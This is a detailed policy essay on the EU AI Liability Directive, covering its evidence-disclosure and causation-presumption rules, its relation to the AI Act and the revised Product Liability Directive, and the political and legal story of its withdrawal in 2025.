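# The withdrawal of the EU AI Liability Directive and its lessons for liability advocacy

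## What would the AI Liability Directive have changed for someone harmed by AI?

The AI Liability Directive (AILD) was a European Union proposal to make it easier for people harmed by artificial intelligence to win compensation in national courts. The European Commission introduced it on 28 September 2022, announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and did so that October. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, described renewed calls for AI liability legislation and interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the gaps that the withdrawal left.

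In the EU, the Commission proposes laws. The elected Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the 27 member states, must both agree before a proposal becomes law. A regulation applies directly, while each member state must write a directive into its own law, a step called transposition.

The Commission planned the AILD as one of a set of three laws. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, aims to prevent harm by placing safety and transparency duties on firms. Its main duties concern "high-risk" systems, meaning those in sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. Public authorities enforce the duties with fines, which go to the state and not to the person harmed. The revised Product Liability Directive (PLD), also adopted in 2024, makes manufacturers pay for certain harms from defective products, which now include software. The AILD was meant for claims that the PLD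 does not reach, where a victim sues under national law because someone's carelessness led an AI system to do damage.

The PLD imposes a form of strict liability, under which the manufacturer pays if its product was defective and caused the harm, however careful the manufacturer was. The AILD concerned fault-based liability, where the defendant pays only if it breached a duty of care and the breach caused the harm. The victim normally has to prove both the breach and that it caused the harm.

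### Why fault is hard to prove

Suppose a 54-year-old woman applies for a job at an insurance company. The insurer screens applications with an AI tool that a software vendor built on a third company's language model. She applies at eleven at night and receives a rejection twenty minutes later. A 35-year-old former colleague with a weaker CV gets an interview. She suspects that the tool marks down older applicants, and she wants to sue for discrimination.

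She does not know whom to sue. The insurer may have set the tool up badly, the vendor may have trained it on a skewed record of past hires, or the underlying model may be biased. Even if she finds a mistake, she has to show that it caused her low score, and quite possibly nobody, including the vendor, can trace how the system got from her CV to a number. The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2024), the proposal as Commission staff updated it in July 2024, warned that victims could face very high up-front costs and much longer proceedings than in cases without AI, and that some would not sue at all.

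### Article 3: getting at the evidence

The AI Act requires firms to keep documentation and logs for high-risk systems, but it gives an injured person no right to see them. Article 3 of the AILD would have given injured people a way to get access to them, but only for high-risk systems. Recruitment tools count as high-risk, so our applicant could have used Article 3.

A rejected job applicant would first have to ask the vendor and the insurer for the training data records and the log of her application. If both refused, she could ask a court to order disclosure, even before suing anyone. She would need to show the judge enough evidence to make her claim plausible. Her CV beside the job advertisement, the time of the rejection and the colleague's interview might be enough, but the text sets no standard for plausibility. This requirement is somewhat circular, because a person with only a suspicion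 needs evidence to get evidence. Cristina Frattone warned in *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), an article on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog, that the test could overwhelm claimants and so defeat the purpose of the rule.

If the court had accepted her request, it could have ordered only the disclosure that was necessary and proportionate, such as the part of the data set that bears on applicants' ages. The vendor would probably have claimed trade secrets, but the court could still have ordered disclosure and restricted access to the documents and the hearing to a small number of people. Once she had sued, she could also have asked the court to order the preservation of records. She could have obtained evidence from a firm outside the lawsuit if she had first made all proportionate attempts to get it from the defendant.

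If a defendant in the lawsuit defies the disclosure order, the court presumes the breach of the duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove. For example, if the vendor withholds its training records, the court presumes that the training data fell short of the AI Act's standard. This presumption is rebuttable, so the vendor can still prove otherwise. The vendor's refusal of her first letter does not trigger it, and neither does a refusal by a firm she has not sued.

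### Article 4: from the mistake to the score

The causal chain in her case has two links. The vendor's carelessness led to a low score, and the low score led to the rejection. Article 4 helped with the first link only. A court would have presumed it if three conditions held:

1. The defendant was at fault, in the sense that it breached a duty of care that directly aims to prevent the kind of damage she suffered. A vendor that forgot to file a document with an authority has broken a rule, but not a rule of this sort.
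2. In the circumstances, it is reasonably likely that the fault influenced the system's output.
3. The claimant has shown that the output gave rise to the damage.

The first condition was even narrower for high-risk systems. A claimant suing the provider (the AI Act's term for the firm that develops a system or puts it on the market) would have had to show a breach of certain AI Act duties: poor training data, too little transparency, no effective human oversight, inadequate accuracy or security, or failure to correct or recall a faulty system. A claimant suing the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, could have shown that it failed to follow the instructions or monitor the system, used unsuitable input data, or breached other duties of care.

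Suppose the records disclosed under the order show that the vendor trained the tool on twenty years of successful applications, nearly all from people under 40, and never checked it for age bias. She argues that this breaches the data standard. It is reasonably likely that such data lowered her score, and the insurer's log shows that the tool rejected everyone below a cut-off. The court now presumes that the bad data caused the low score, so she does not need an expert to reconstruct the calculation. The vendor can still rebut the presumption, for example by running her application again with a later birth year and showing that the score does not change.

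A defendant could also avoid the presumption by showing that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the link herself. The Commission hoped this would encourage firms to disclose evidence. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption applied only where the court found it "excessively difficult" for the claimant to prove causation. She would not have had to explain how the system works to show this, but she could not have obtained a disclosure order under Article 3. Frattone also pointed out in the Verfassungsblog article that "excessively difficult" was vague enough for courts in different countries to interpret it differently.

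### What the proposal left to national law

The AILD would have created no strict liability and no new right to sue. Claims would still have had to rest on national law or other EU law, and national law would still have defined fault, compensable losses and time limits. Member states could have kept rules more favourable to victims. In 2020 the European Parliament had called for strict liability for operators of high-risk systems, according to *AI liability directive*, its running summary of the file. The European Commission chose the mildest option, after most of the businesses that answered its consultation had called strict liability disproportionate. It promised to consider strict liability and compulsory insurance again five years after transposition.

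The July 2024 update, which followed the adoption of the AI Act, changed little of this. Commission staff replaced "user" with "deployer" and corrected the references to the AI Act. They also changed the list of deployers' breaches, requiring input data to be sufficiently representative as well as relevant and listing failure to monitor a system separately. A study for the Parliament that September proposed a much broader liability law covering software in general.

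### If a recruiter made the final decision

In the example so far, the tool rejected the applicant by itself. The insurer may well reply that the tool only ranks applicants and that a recruiter decides. That reply could have defeated her claim under the AILD. Recital 15, in the proposal's preamble, excluded damage that follows from a human assessment where the AI system "only provided information or advice". The European Commission reasoned that a claimant can trace such damage to a human act, so causation is no harder to prove than in a case without AI.

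This is reasonable when a recruiter reads every application and glances at the score afterwards, but it fits badly when a recruiter has 900 applications, opens the top thirty and never sees hers. A person formally made the decision, but in practice the score had determined it. Frattone thought the recital weakened the directive significantly, and suggested a way round it in the Verfassungsblog article. In the SCHUFA case, which concerned credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice considered how strongly the final decision drew on the automated one. By analogy, a court might hold that a human assessment did not cause the harm if the AI system's recommendation had substantially shaped it. The argument is good, but no court will now rule on it under this directive, and an employer could easily have prepared for it by having the recruiter type a line of reasons before confirming each rejection.

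### The same claim without the AILD

Without the directive, she can still sue using whatever tools her country's law provides. EU equal-treatment law, which is not specific to AI, gives her some help against the insurer. Once a job applicant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the employer has to disprove it. The difficulty for her is getting those facts. In the Meister case of 2012, the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else, although a court may count the employer's silence against it.

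Because the vendor would not have been her employer, she will usually have to sue it under general fault rules and prove both the breach and its effect on her score. Her access to the training records depends on where she lives. Several member states have no procedure like the one in Article 3, which was one reason for the Council's objections. Courts have also differed over secrecy. Germany's Federal Court of Justice protected a credit-scoring formula as a trade secret in 2014, while the District Court of The Hague found in 2020 that an automated system for detecting welfare fraud violated the right to private life. The AILD would therefore have made more difference to her claim against the vendor, the party whose conduct she knows least about.

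The AI Act does not replace what the AILD would have given her. It lets her complain to a market surveillance authority, but Nannini (2025) observes in *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity* that such a complaint is an administrative procedure, which is very different from a remedy in court. She also has a right to an explanation, but it does not entitle her to damages. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, also postpones the obligations for high-risk systems whose breach she would want to prove. Articles 3 and 4 of the AILD relied heavily on those obligations, so even if the directive had passed, it would have been less useful to her until they took effect.

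### A broken ankle instead of a rejection

Suppose that a delivery robot with AI steering knocks the same woman down and breaks her ankle. Her position is much better, because the European Union's revised PLD, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers physical injury. She has to prove that the robot was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm.

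The PLD also contains tools similar to the AILD's two, and they apply to every product, whatever its risk class. Once she has sued and made her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. The court presumes that the robot was defective if the manufacturer does not comply, if the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such injuries, or if it obviously malfunctioned. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. According to the PLD's preamble, she does not have to explain an AI system's characteristics. If two firms are liable, one for the robot and one for its steering software, she can claim the whole sum from either. If the manufacturer is based outside the EU, she can sue the importer.

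All this applies only to a closed list of harms: death and personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health; damage to property, unless the owner uses it exclusively for work; and the loss or corruption of data that nobody uses professionally. Januschewsky (2026) noted in *Neue Produkthaftung*, a guide for small software firms in Austria, that the 500-euro excess on property damage disappears there. Companies cannot claim under the PLD. Discrimination, invasion of privacy and pure economic loss (money lost without injury or damage to property) do not trigger liability by themselves, so the rejected applicant is not covered. If the rejection had made her clinically depressed, she might claim for damage to her psychological health, but she would have to persuade a court that a biased ranking is a lack of safety, which seems a stretch.

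Injured people can lose under the PLD too. The manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was on the market and under its control. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, so a firm can't rely on its own ignorance. This state-of-the-art defence could matter a great deal for AI systems whose failures surprise even specialists. Frattone argued in the Verfassungsblog article that national fault law may then apply, and that the AILD's help with proof would have been particularly valuable there. That seems only partly right, because a firm has rarely been careless in missing a defect that nobody could have found. The victim would need to rely on some other breach, such as missing human oversight. Member states may depart from the defence within limits, and Finland will continue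 to exclude it, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey of national implementation by the law firm Reed Smith.

The new rules apply to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", which left out the day itself, and the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this in May to "after 8 December". Products on the market before 9 December stay under the 1985 directive, which did not mention software.

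Member states have to transpose the PLD by the same date, and many will be late. In late summer 2026 Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft legislation, seven at an early stage and five with no known public movement. Germany has since finished too, bringing the total to at least four. Its parliament passed the law on 8 October, and the official gazette published it on 27 October. Austria's justice ministry closed its consultation on a draft on 12 November, but Januschewsky could find no government bill in parliament on 4 December, five days before the deadline. As a rule, people cannot rely on an untransposed directive against a private company. Someone injured by a new AI product in a country that misses the deadline may therefore have to sue under the old national law, which the judge would interpret in line with the new directive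 as far as the old law's wording allows.

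## Why did the Commission withdraw the directive, and what did Axel Voss object to?

The Commission said it withdrew the directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" on the text. Axel Voss, a German member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) who led the Parliament's work on the proposal as rapporteur, thought the Commission had given in to technology companies. Papers from 2024 support much of the Commission's account. They show that many governments disliked the directive and that France wanted to stop negotiating altogether. But the Commission's new drive to simplify EU rules better explains why it gave up in February 2025, three weeks after Voss had published a timetable for finishing the law.

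### From Voss's timetable to the Official Journal

Parliament and the Council had largely put the AILD aside until the AI Act passed, and Voss tried to revive it on 21 January 2025. According to the European Parliament's summary of the file, he planned a draft report for 4 June, a vote in the legal affairs committee (JURI) in January 2026 and a full Parliament vote in February 2026. Freeman, a litigator at the law firm Covington, recounts that Voss opened a six-week consultation on 3 February 2025. Eight days later, the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the proposal.

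The Commission seems to have added the AILD late to its list of planned withdrawals. A draft of its annual work programme listed 28 withdrawals, according to Agence Europe's *Work programme for 2025 focused on simplifying EU rules*, and the final version listed 37. The news site Euractiv published a preliminary annex on 5 February, as The Good Lobby's *The European Commission's work programme for 2025* (2025) noted the next day. Orgalim, an industry association, wrote that the Commission added the AILD on the evening of Tuesday, 11 February. Orgalim may only have meant that the version published that evening was the first to include it.

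The European Commission stated its reason for withdrawing the AILD in the annex to its work programme, *Anhang zum Arbeitsprogramm der Europäischen Kommission für 2025* (2025). Beside the AILD, number 32 on the list, it wrote "no foreseeable agreement" and promised to assess whether to table another proposal or choose another approach. It described seven other proposals in the same category as "blocked", but for the AILD it only predicted that the talks would fail.

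Maroš Šefčovič, the commissioner who presented the programme in Strasbourg, said proposals on the list had been stuck "sometimes for many years", as Kroet reported in *Don't drop AI liability mechanism, lead lawmaker warns Commission*. That description fits the oldest entries, from 2008 and 2011, much better than the AILD, which was less than two and a half years old and had spent most of that time waiting for another law. Šefčovič also called the list an invitation to debate. The Commission could keep a proposal if Parliament and the Council committed to extensive work on it in the coming year.

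The offer seems to have been genuine, since only 32 of the 37 entries are in the final list, reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025). The five missing entries include a 2008 equal-treatment directive, which the Commission had described in February as blocked. But the governments did not take up the offer for the AILD. Poland, which chaired Council meetings in the first half of 2025, had expressed interest in continuing with it. But governments had no plans to discuss the withdrawal at working level, according to Euronews' *European Parliament to grill Commission over ditched AI liability rules*.

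On 18 February, a week after the announcement, the political groups' coordinators in the Parliament's internal market committee (IMCO) decided to keep working on the AILD. IMCO was responsible for an opinion on the directive, while JURI led the work. Kroet's *Lawmakers reject Commission decision to scrap planned AI liability rules* reported the decision at the time, so Nannini's date of May is a mistake. Continuing the work did not mean supporting the directive. Kosma Złotowski, the Polish conservative drafting IMCO's opinion, had called the AILD "premature and unnecessary" in January and still wanted to reject it in March, according to Agence Europe's article that month, *In European Parliament, directive on artificial intelligence liability given fragile reprieve*.

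IMCO adopted his position on 20 May by 32 votes to 15 and asked JURI to propose rejection, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*. Sasdelli's note for the law firm Bird & Bird, *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, dates the opinion to 24 February, but the Parliament's summary also gives May.

JURI was less friendly to the Commission. On 9 April Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, came to present a new plan for European AI but faced lengthy questions about the AILD instead. Agence Europe headlined its report *Henna Virkkunen evasive in response to criticism from Committee on Legal Affairs*. Voss, who had protested in a letter with Brando Benifei two days earlier, told the hearing that simplification was a trend but a true digital single market still needed liability rules.

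The Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July and published it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, on 6 October. JURI could still have asked the Parliament to sue, but on 3 December it decided not to by an overwhelming majority, according to *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers* (Bertuzzi, 2025). That majority overstates support for the withdrawal, because progressive members gave up the idea of suing partly to protect their case in another lawsuit.

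The Parliament never voted on the AILD. The law firm Wiggin wrote that the Parliament had adopted it in March 2024, probably confusing it with the AI Act and the PLD, which the Parliament did vote on that month.

### Voss's case

Voss called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake". He argued that without common rules, 27 national legal systems would decide who pays for harm from AI, and that this would suffocate European start-ups and smaller firms. For example, if the vendor in the recruitment example sells its tool in ten countries, it needs to know in each of them whether a court can make it hand over training records and who has to prove what. A large American company can pay lawyers to find out. Voss predicted "legal uncertainty, corporate power imbalances, and a Wild West approach" that would benefit only Big Tech.

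The Commission could be accused of inconsistency, because that same week its president, Ursula von der Leyen, told the AI Action Summit in Paris that the AI Act was valuable for replacing 27 sets of national rules with one. The AILD would have done much less to unify liability rules, however. The vendor would still have faced ten legal systems, with a common minimum on evidence and causation.

Lawyers who spoke to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, disagreed about how much the national differences matter. Peter Craddock of Keller and Heckman said the differences do not usually change the outcome greatly. Ani Nozadze of Compliance & Risks expected a patchwork of national rules that would cost smaller firms the most.

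Voss also objected to the claim that the AI Act had made the directive unnecessary. The AI Act is meant to prevent harm, whereas the directive would have applied only after harm occurred. This is his best argument, because the AI Act's fines do not compensate the rejected applicant.

His adviser Kai Zenner went further in *AI Liability Directive: Why the EU needs it*, an article by the law firm Simmons & Simmons. Zenner claimed that the directive would create no regulatory burden, since it added no legal obligations and required no changes to the design of AI systems. That is formally true, but a firm that expects to lose lawsuits will spend money to avoid them, and liability law is partly meant to have that effect. Denmark had complained about this effect in 2024, fearing that a broad presumption would push makers of low-risk systems to pay for safeguards that the AI Act requires only for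 high-risk ones.

Voss's most serious accusation was that the Commission's sudden U-turn was "likely" due to pressure from lobbyists who saw any liability rules as an existential threat to their business, as he told the IAPP. Industry had lobbied publicly against the directive, but it is harder to establish whether this changed the Commission's mind, and Voss offered no evidence beyond the timing.

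Voss presented much of this argument in a LinkedIn post, which *EU scraps proposed AI rules in wake of Paris summit* (Coulter, 2025) quoted at length. Nannini, citing reporting by Luca Bertuzzi of the regulatory news service MLex, writes that the post disappeared within 24 hours, "assumedly" under pressure from the EPP's leadership. Nannini treats this as the silencing of a senior politician. That seems too strong, even if the party did pressure him, because Voss had given Euronews the same statement and was still attacking the withdrawal in JURI two months later.

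### What governments disliked

The objections in the Council predated the debate of February 2025 and were more detailed than that debate suggests. In September 2024 Hungary, which then chaired Council meetings, asked governments for comments on the disclosure rules in Article 3 and the presumption of causation in Article 4. Fourteen replied. Their answers, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), show several kinds of opposition, and some critics wanted to give victims more help than the Commission had offered.

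France was the firmest opponent. It wrote that special fault rules for AI did "not seem justified", because French judges can already order evidence before a trial and presume a causal link, and because the revised PLD covers AI. It said the text had so many exceptions that it might obstruct fair compensation, and it asked the Council not to resume negotiations. It noted that a majority of member states had expressed major reservations about continuing at a meeting on 17 May 2024. France also criticised the proposal for leaving out providers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models, on whom the AI Act had since placed new duties.

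Governments disagreed about disclosure before a lawsuit, and their positions followed their existing law. Sweden already had similar rules and saw no need for new ones. Finland allowed courts to secure evidence in advance only in limited cases and "strongly" opposed a pre-trial disclosure procedure. Belgian law had no concept of a potential claimant, and Austria generally did not permit the collection of evidence before a case began. Lithuania thought that Article 3 interfered too deeply with national procedure and that requiring people to sue first helped prevent abuse. Italy worried about unfounded claims. These are reasonable concerns for a justice ministry, but some of the strongest resistance came from countries where Article 3 would have given injured people new access to evidence.

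The complaints about complexity are the most damaging, since supporters of the proposal made them too. The Netherlands supported its aims and liked rebuttable presumptions in general, but concluded that Article 4 would make life harder for Dutch claimants. It gave the example of an AI vacuum cleaner that bumps into a baby chair. The software may have failed to recognise the chair, or the steering mechanism may have broken after the software recognised it. The claimant would have to prove that the AI system's output, or its failure to produce one, caused the accident before the court presumed anything, but she usually can't tell which part failed. The Dutch government suggested workshops on concrete cases, followed by a simpler text.

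Belgium agreed that victims would gain too little to justify the complexity. It asked why people harmed by low-risk systems deserved less protection, and thought it would have been better to put special rules for AI in the PLD. Latvia wanted the Council to consider strict liability, particularly for AI systems that the AI Act prohibits. Croatia accepted the presumption, while Lithuania, Austria and Italy could accept one in some form.

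Czechia found it difficult to judge whether the rules were necessary "when we do not yet have any experience with such cases". It also feared that special fault rules would draw attention away from Czech strict-liability regimes that serve victims better. A legislature should want evidence of a problem before it writes a detailed remedy, but cases may be scarce partly because some victims never sue, as the Commission had warned.

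On 25 October, Hungary responded with a much simpler Article 4 in the Council of the European Union's *Presidency discussion paper on the AI Liability Directive proposal* (2024). The new version removed the distinction between high-risk and other systems, the list of AI Act breaches, the exception for claimants with reasonable access to evidence, and the "excessively difficult" test. The claimant would still have had to prove that the AI system's output caused the damage.

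The new draft addressed many of the Dutch and Belgian complaints, but it went against Denmark's wish to limit the whole directive to high-risk systems. When officials met on 11 November, several governments, including France, Italy and Denmark, questioned the directive's added value, according to MLex's *EU countries voice opposition to draft European AI Liability Directive*.

### Industry's objection and Schwab's advice to wait

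DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association, supported the sceptical governments that month. In its *Statement on the AI Liability Directive* (2024), director-general Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl argued that the EU did not need the AILD now that the PLD covered software, and that no examples showed a need for extra legislation. She added that "the easiest burden to remove is one yet to be put in place". CCIA Europe, which also represents technology companies, welcomed the withdrawal in February.

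The claim of overlap holds for the woman injured by the delivery robot but not for the rejected job applicant. Even for physical harm, the overlap may be incomplete. Researchers presenting the Parliament's study of the AILD told JURI on 30 January that large language models such as ChatGPT could fall outside the PLD.

Even so, many MEPs shared industry's view. Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* reports that Svenja Hahn, a German liberal, called the directive "profoundly unnecessary and even problematic". Złotowski wanted to see the full effect of the PLD first.

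Andreas Schwab, a German MEP from Voss's own party, made the more moderate case in IMCO on 18 February. He said that legislation had to be "watertight first", and proposed concentrating on the AI Act and reconsidering in two years whether the EU needed separate liability rules. That was sensible advice at the time, but the EU has since postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, so the two years will probably end in February 2027 with little experience to assess. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, directly answered the charge that the proposal would burden business, saying that it was there to protect people and small firms, not to bully companies.

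### Deadlock, simplification or American pressure?

The evidence for deadlock dates from well before the withdrawal. Bertuzzi (2024) wrote in *France leads charge in effort to torpedo EU's AI Liability Directive*, on 24 October 2024, that the proposal's future "hangs by a thread". Ioana Mazilescu, a Commission official working on the file, told IMCO on 18 February 2025 that difficulties with it were the main reason for the withdrawal. But "deadlock" is a strong word for talks that had not got beyond working level. Governments had never voted, Hungary had just offered them a simpler text, and Poland was willing to go on. The Commission also knew about the resistance when it updated the proposal in July 2024, two months after the meeting at which, by France's account, most governments had expressed reservations.

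By February, early in von der Leyen's second term, the Commission's priorities had shifted to simplification and competitiveness. By the count in the European Commission's *Commission work programme 2025* (2025), 11 of the 18 legislative initiatives in the new programme aimed to simplify. According to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers, users see EU's AI liability law dropped*, Virkkunen pushed strongly for the withdrawal, while Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for the directive, was "not fully invested" in defending it. Nannini writes that McGrath was publicly defending the directive on the day his colleagues decided to drop it. These accounts can both be true if McGrath defended the directive more strongly in public than inside the Commission.

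The proposal was contested and had a lukewarm sponsor, so it was easy to give up for a Commission that wanted to show it was cutting rules. Virkkunen later gave a different reason from "no foreseeable agreement". According to Kowatek's *Europe denies dropping AI liability rules under pressure from Trump*, she told the Financial Times that the EU was scrapping the proposal to boost competitiveness by reducing red tape.

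In the same interview, Virkkunen denied that the Trump administration had influenced the decision. The suspicion is understandable because US Vice President JD Vance attacked further regulation of AI at the Paris summit on 11 February, and the Commission published its list that evening. A week later, Benifei spoke of pressure from "global allies" as well as from industry. Nannini reads the timing as a deliberate move towards American priorities.

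But most of the relevant evidence predates the speech. France asked to stop the talks in October, DIGITALEUROPE asked for the directive's removal in November, Złotowski recommended rejection in January, and the Commission had drafted its simplification programme by early February. Frattone concluded in the Verfassungsblog article that American opposition may have influenced the Commission, but that the directive's prospects were already poor before the summit.

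The late addition to the list is the only fact that allows for a larger American role. If the AILD was missing from the draft of early February, something prompted the Commission to add it in the last few days, and American officials could have privately shared their views before Vance spoke. Virkkunen's campaign for simplification could just as easily have prompted the addition, and nobody has produced a document or a witness connecting Washington to the decision. Her denial does not settle the matter, since she was the commissioner who had pushed for the withdrawal.

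## Why did this law fall when the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive passed?

The Commission proposed the AILD and the revised PLD on the same day in September 2022. The PLD became law two years later, while the AILD never reached a vote. Part of the reason is that the AILD was a companion law, a separate proposal meant to supply something the AI Act left out, and lawmakers made it wait until they had finished the AI Act. The wait seems to have done more damage than companion status itself, because the PLD belonged to the same set of three laws and still passed, and in 2025 the Commission also withdrew proposals that were not companion laws.

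### Waiting for the AI Act

The AILD took its definitions and many of its duties from the AI Act, so lawmakers could not settle its wording while they were still negotiating the Act. According to the European Parliament's summary of the file, they suspended discussions until they had adopted the AI Act, and resumed when the Commission sent an updated text in July 2024. By then, 22 months had passed since the Commission proposed the AILD, and voters had elected a new Parliament. A new Commission took office that December with simplification as a priority. The PLD did not depend on the AI Act, so it did not have to wait. The outgoing Parliament approved it in March 2024, leaving little more than formalities for the autumn.

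Sasdelli writes that governments had shown little interest in the AILD since its presentation, and their reservations predate the election. The delay therefore did not create the opposition, but it gave the Commission more time in which it could withdraw the proposal by itself. The Commission can do this as long as the Council has not acted on a proposal, whereas changing an adopted law requires the agreement of Parliament and the Council. When the Commission wanted to relax the AI Act, it had to negotiate, and the Act remained law with later deadlines.

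### How far the power to withdraw goes

The EU's Court of Justice set limits on the Commission's power to withdraw proposals in *Council v Commission* (2015). The Commission had proposed a faster procedure for emergency loans to countries outside the EU, under which it would approve each loan itself. Parliament and the Council preferred to keep deciding on every loan. The Commission withdrew the proposal in May 2013, when the two institutions were about to agree, and the Council sued.

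The Court sided with the Commission, holding that the right to propose laws includes a right to withdraw them, but this is not a veto. The Commission must tell Parliament and the Council its reasons and, if one of them sues, support those reasons with "cogent evidence or arguments". It must also cooperate sincerely, which includes considering the concerns behind an amendment it dislikes. In the loans case, the amendment would have defeated the proposal's main purpose, which was speed, and the Commission had been warning negotiators for more than two months.

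The AILD's withdrawal differed from the loans case because nobody had agreed on an amendment that would have ruined the proposal. The Council itself had argued in the loans case that the Commission may withdraw a proposal when a long lack of progress "presages failure". The Commission could also have relied on the governments' written objections, and the Court accepts brief reasons when the other side knows the context. Parliament could have replied that the talks had made little progress because everyone was waiting for the AI Act, and that Virkkunen had since explained the withdrawal as a way to cut red tape. Frattone, writing on Verfassungsblog, expected the Court to uphold the withdrawal unless the Commission failed to justify it adequately. That is probably right, although the Commission's case was weaker than in 2013.

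Some members resisted. On 8 May 2025 Bernd Lange, who led the group of committee chairs, asked the Parliament's president to formally oppose four withdrawals, including the AILD's, according to Wired-Gov's *Dispatch from Brussels* (2025). In July Tiemo Wölken, a German Social Democrat, decided to take the Commission to court over its lack of transparency about the AILD and a bill on patents, according to Agence Europe's *Tiemo Wölken takes European Commission to court over withdrawal of ‘AILD’ Directive*. But JURI voted 20 to 2, with one abstention, not to challenge the AILD's withdrawal itself, according to minutes from the European Parliament (2025).

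Parliament did sue over the patents bill, which covered patents needed to use standards such as 5G and Wi-Fi. Members backed the lawsuit by 334 votes to 294 (Euronews, 2025). The Commission had withdrawn the bill in the same notice as the AILD and for the same stated reason, the lack of a "foreseeable agreement". Parliament argues that the Commission ended the procedure prematurely and without cogent evidence (Official Journal of the European Union, *Action brought on 14 November 2025*, 2026).

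Preiss (2025), in *SEP Regulation court clash will test EU Commission's right to withdraw bills*, expects Parliament's lawsuit over the patents proposal to take several years and to be hard to win. The Commission won in 2015 even though ministers had already agreed on their position, which they had not done on patents. It may also argue that its priorities have legitimately changed. If the judges reject that argument, the Commission will find it harder to withdraw proposals made by a previous Commission. Even then, the AILD would stay withdrawn, because Parliament asked the Court to annul only the patents decision and the deadline for a separate lawsuit has passed.

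### Duties that start later than planned

The AILD also depended on the AI Act's timetable. The 2026 omnibus moved the start of the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including recruitment tools, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems built into products, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, an association of leasing companies. Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) reports that members approved the changes by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* attributes the delay partly to companies still lacking the technical standards needed to put the duties into practice.

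If the EU had adopted the AILD together with the AI Act in mid-2024, member states would have had two years to transpose it, and the rejected job applicant could have relied on it from mid-2026. But the vendor would not have been bound by the AI Act duties on which Article 4 relied until December 2027, so until then the presumption would have been useless against it. A claimant harmed by a low-risk system could meanwhile have relied on an ordinary duty of care under national law. Unless courts had found a way round this, the directive would have given the least help with high-risk systems, lawmakers' main concern, for more than a year.

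Voss's actual timetable would mostly have removed the problem. Parliament would have voted in February 2026 and would still have had to reach agreement with the Council. With two years for transposition, the directive could hardly have applied before 2028, by which time the duties for recruitment tools will already be in force. The omnibus cannot explain the AILD's fall either, because the omnibus became law nine months after the withdrawal.

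Dependence on the AI Act hurt the AILD earlier by giving opponents a reason to wait. One objection in IMCO's draft opinion was that the Commission had not yet issued guidelines on what counts as an "AI system", so nobody knew which technologies the directive would cover, according to BABL AI's *European Parliament Committee Opposes AI Liability Directive, Citing Innovation Risks*. Lawmakers could have reduced this dependence, since Hungary's simpler Article 4 of October 2024 had already dropped the list of AI Act breaches. National fault law has a milder version of the same problem because, as Frattone notes, courts can use the AI Act's duties as benchmarks for carelessness.

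### Did someone promise a liability law?

In April 2025 Voss and Benifei wrote to von der Leyen, McGrath and Virkkunen. They asked the Commission to include an updated AILD in the digital simplification package due at the end of the year, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI*. According to Nannini, they also made the more serious claim that negotiators had left key safeguards out of the AI Act on the promise that the AILD would cover them.

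If so, the withdrawal broke a bargain, and it shows a general danger of companion laws. Supporters of victims' rights can refuse to agree to the main law while it is under negotiation, but they have much less to bargain with once they have accepted a weaker text and it has passed.

But the evidence for a promise is thin. Nannini does not name the safeguards or say who made the promise, and seems to have confused the two MEPs' letter with one from civil-society groups. Nannini cites the civil-society letter instead of the MEPs' letter, and dates the MEPs' letter to 7 April, the date on CDT's *Open Letter to the European Commission* (2025), in which civil-society groups called for new liability rules. techUK's *Dispatch from Brussels* (2025) places the MEPs' letter after the committee hearings of 8 and 9 April. The summary in MLex's *AI Liability Directive withdrawal in EU triggers concern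 over legal gaps* (2025) mentions fragmentation and weaker protection for victims, but no promise.

Voss and Benifei were in a position to know. Both helped negotiate the AI Act for Parliament, and they signed a letter about its code of practice in that capacity (Benifei, Artigas and colleagues, 2025). But they also had an interest in describing the AILD as something the Commission owed them. The AI Act's preamble preserves people's existing rights to compensation and names the 1985 product liability directive, but not the AILD. Governments were also unlikely to have promised much. By France's account, most of them expressed major reservations about the AILD four days before the Council gave the AI Act its final approval.

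It is easier to believe a weaker version of the claim, that negotiators could leave compensation out of the AI Act because the Commission had already proposed a separate law on it. It would have been reasonable for them to expect that law to pass, but the Council was not obliged to agree to anything.

### Unnecessary and premature at once

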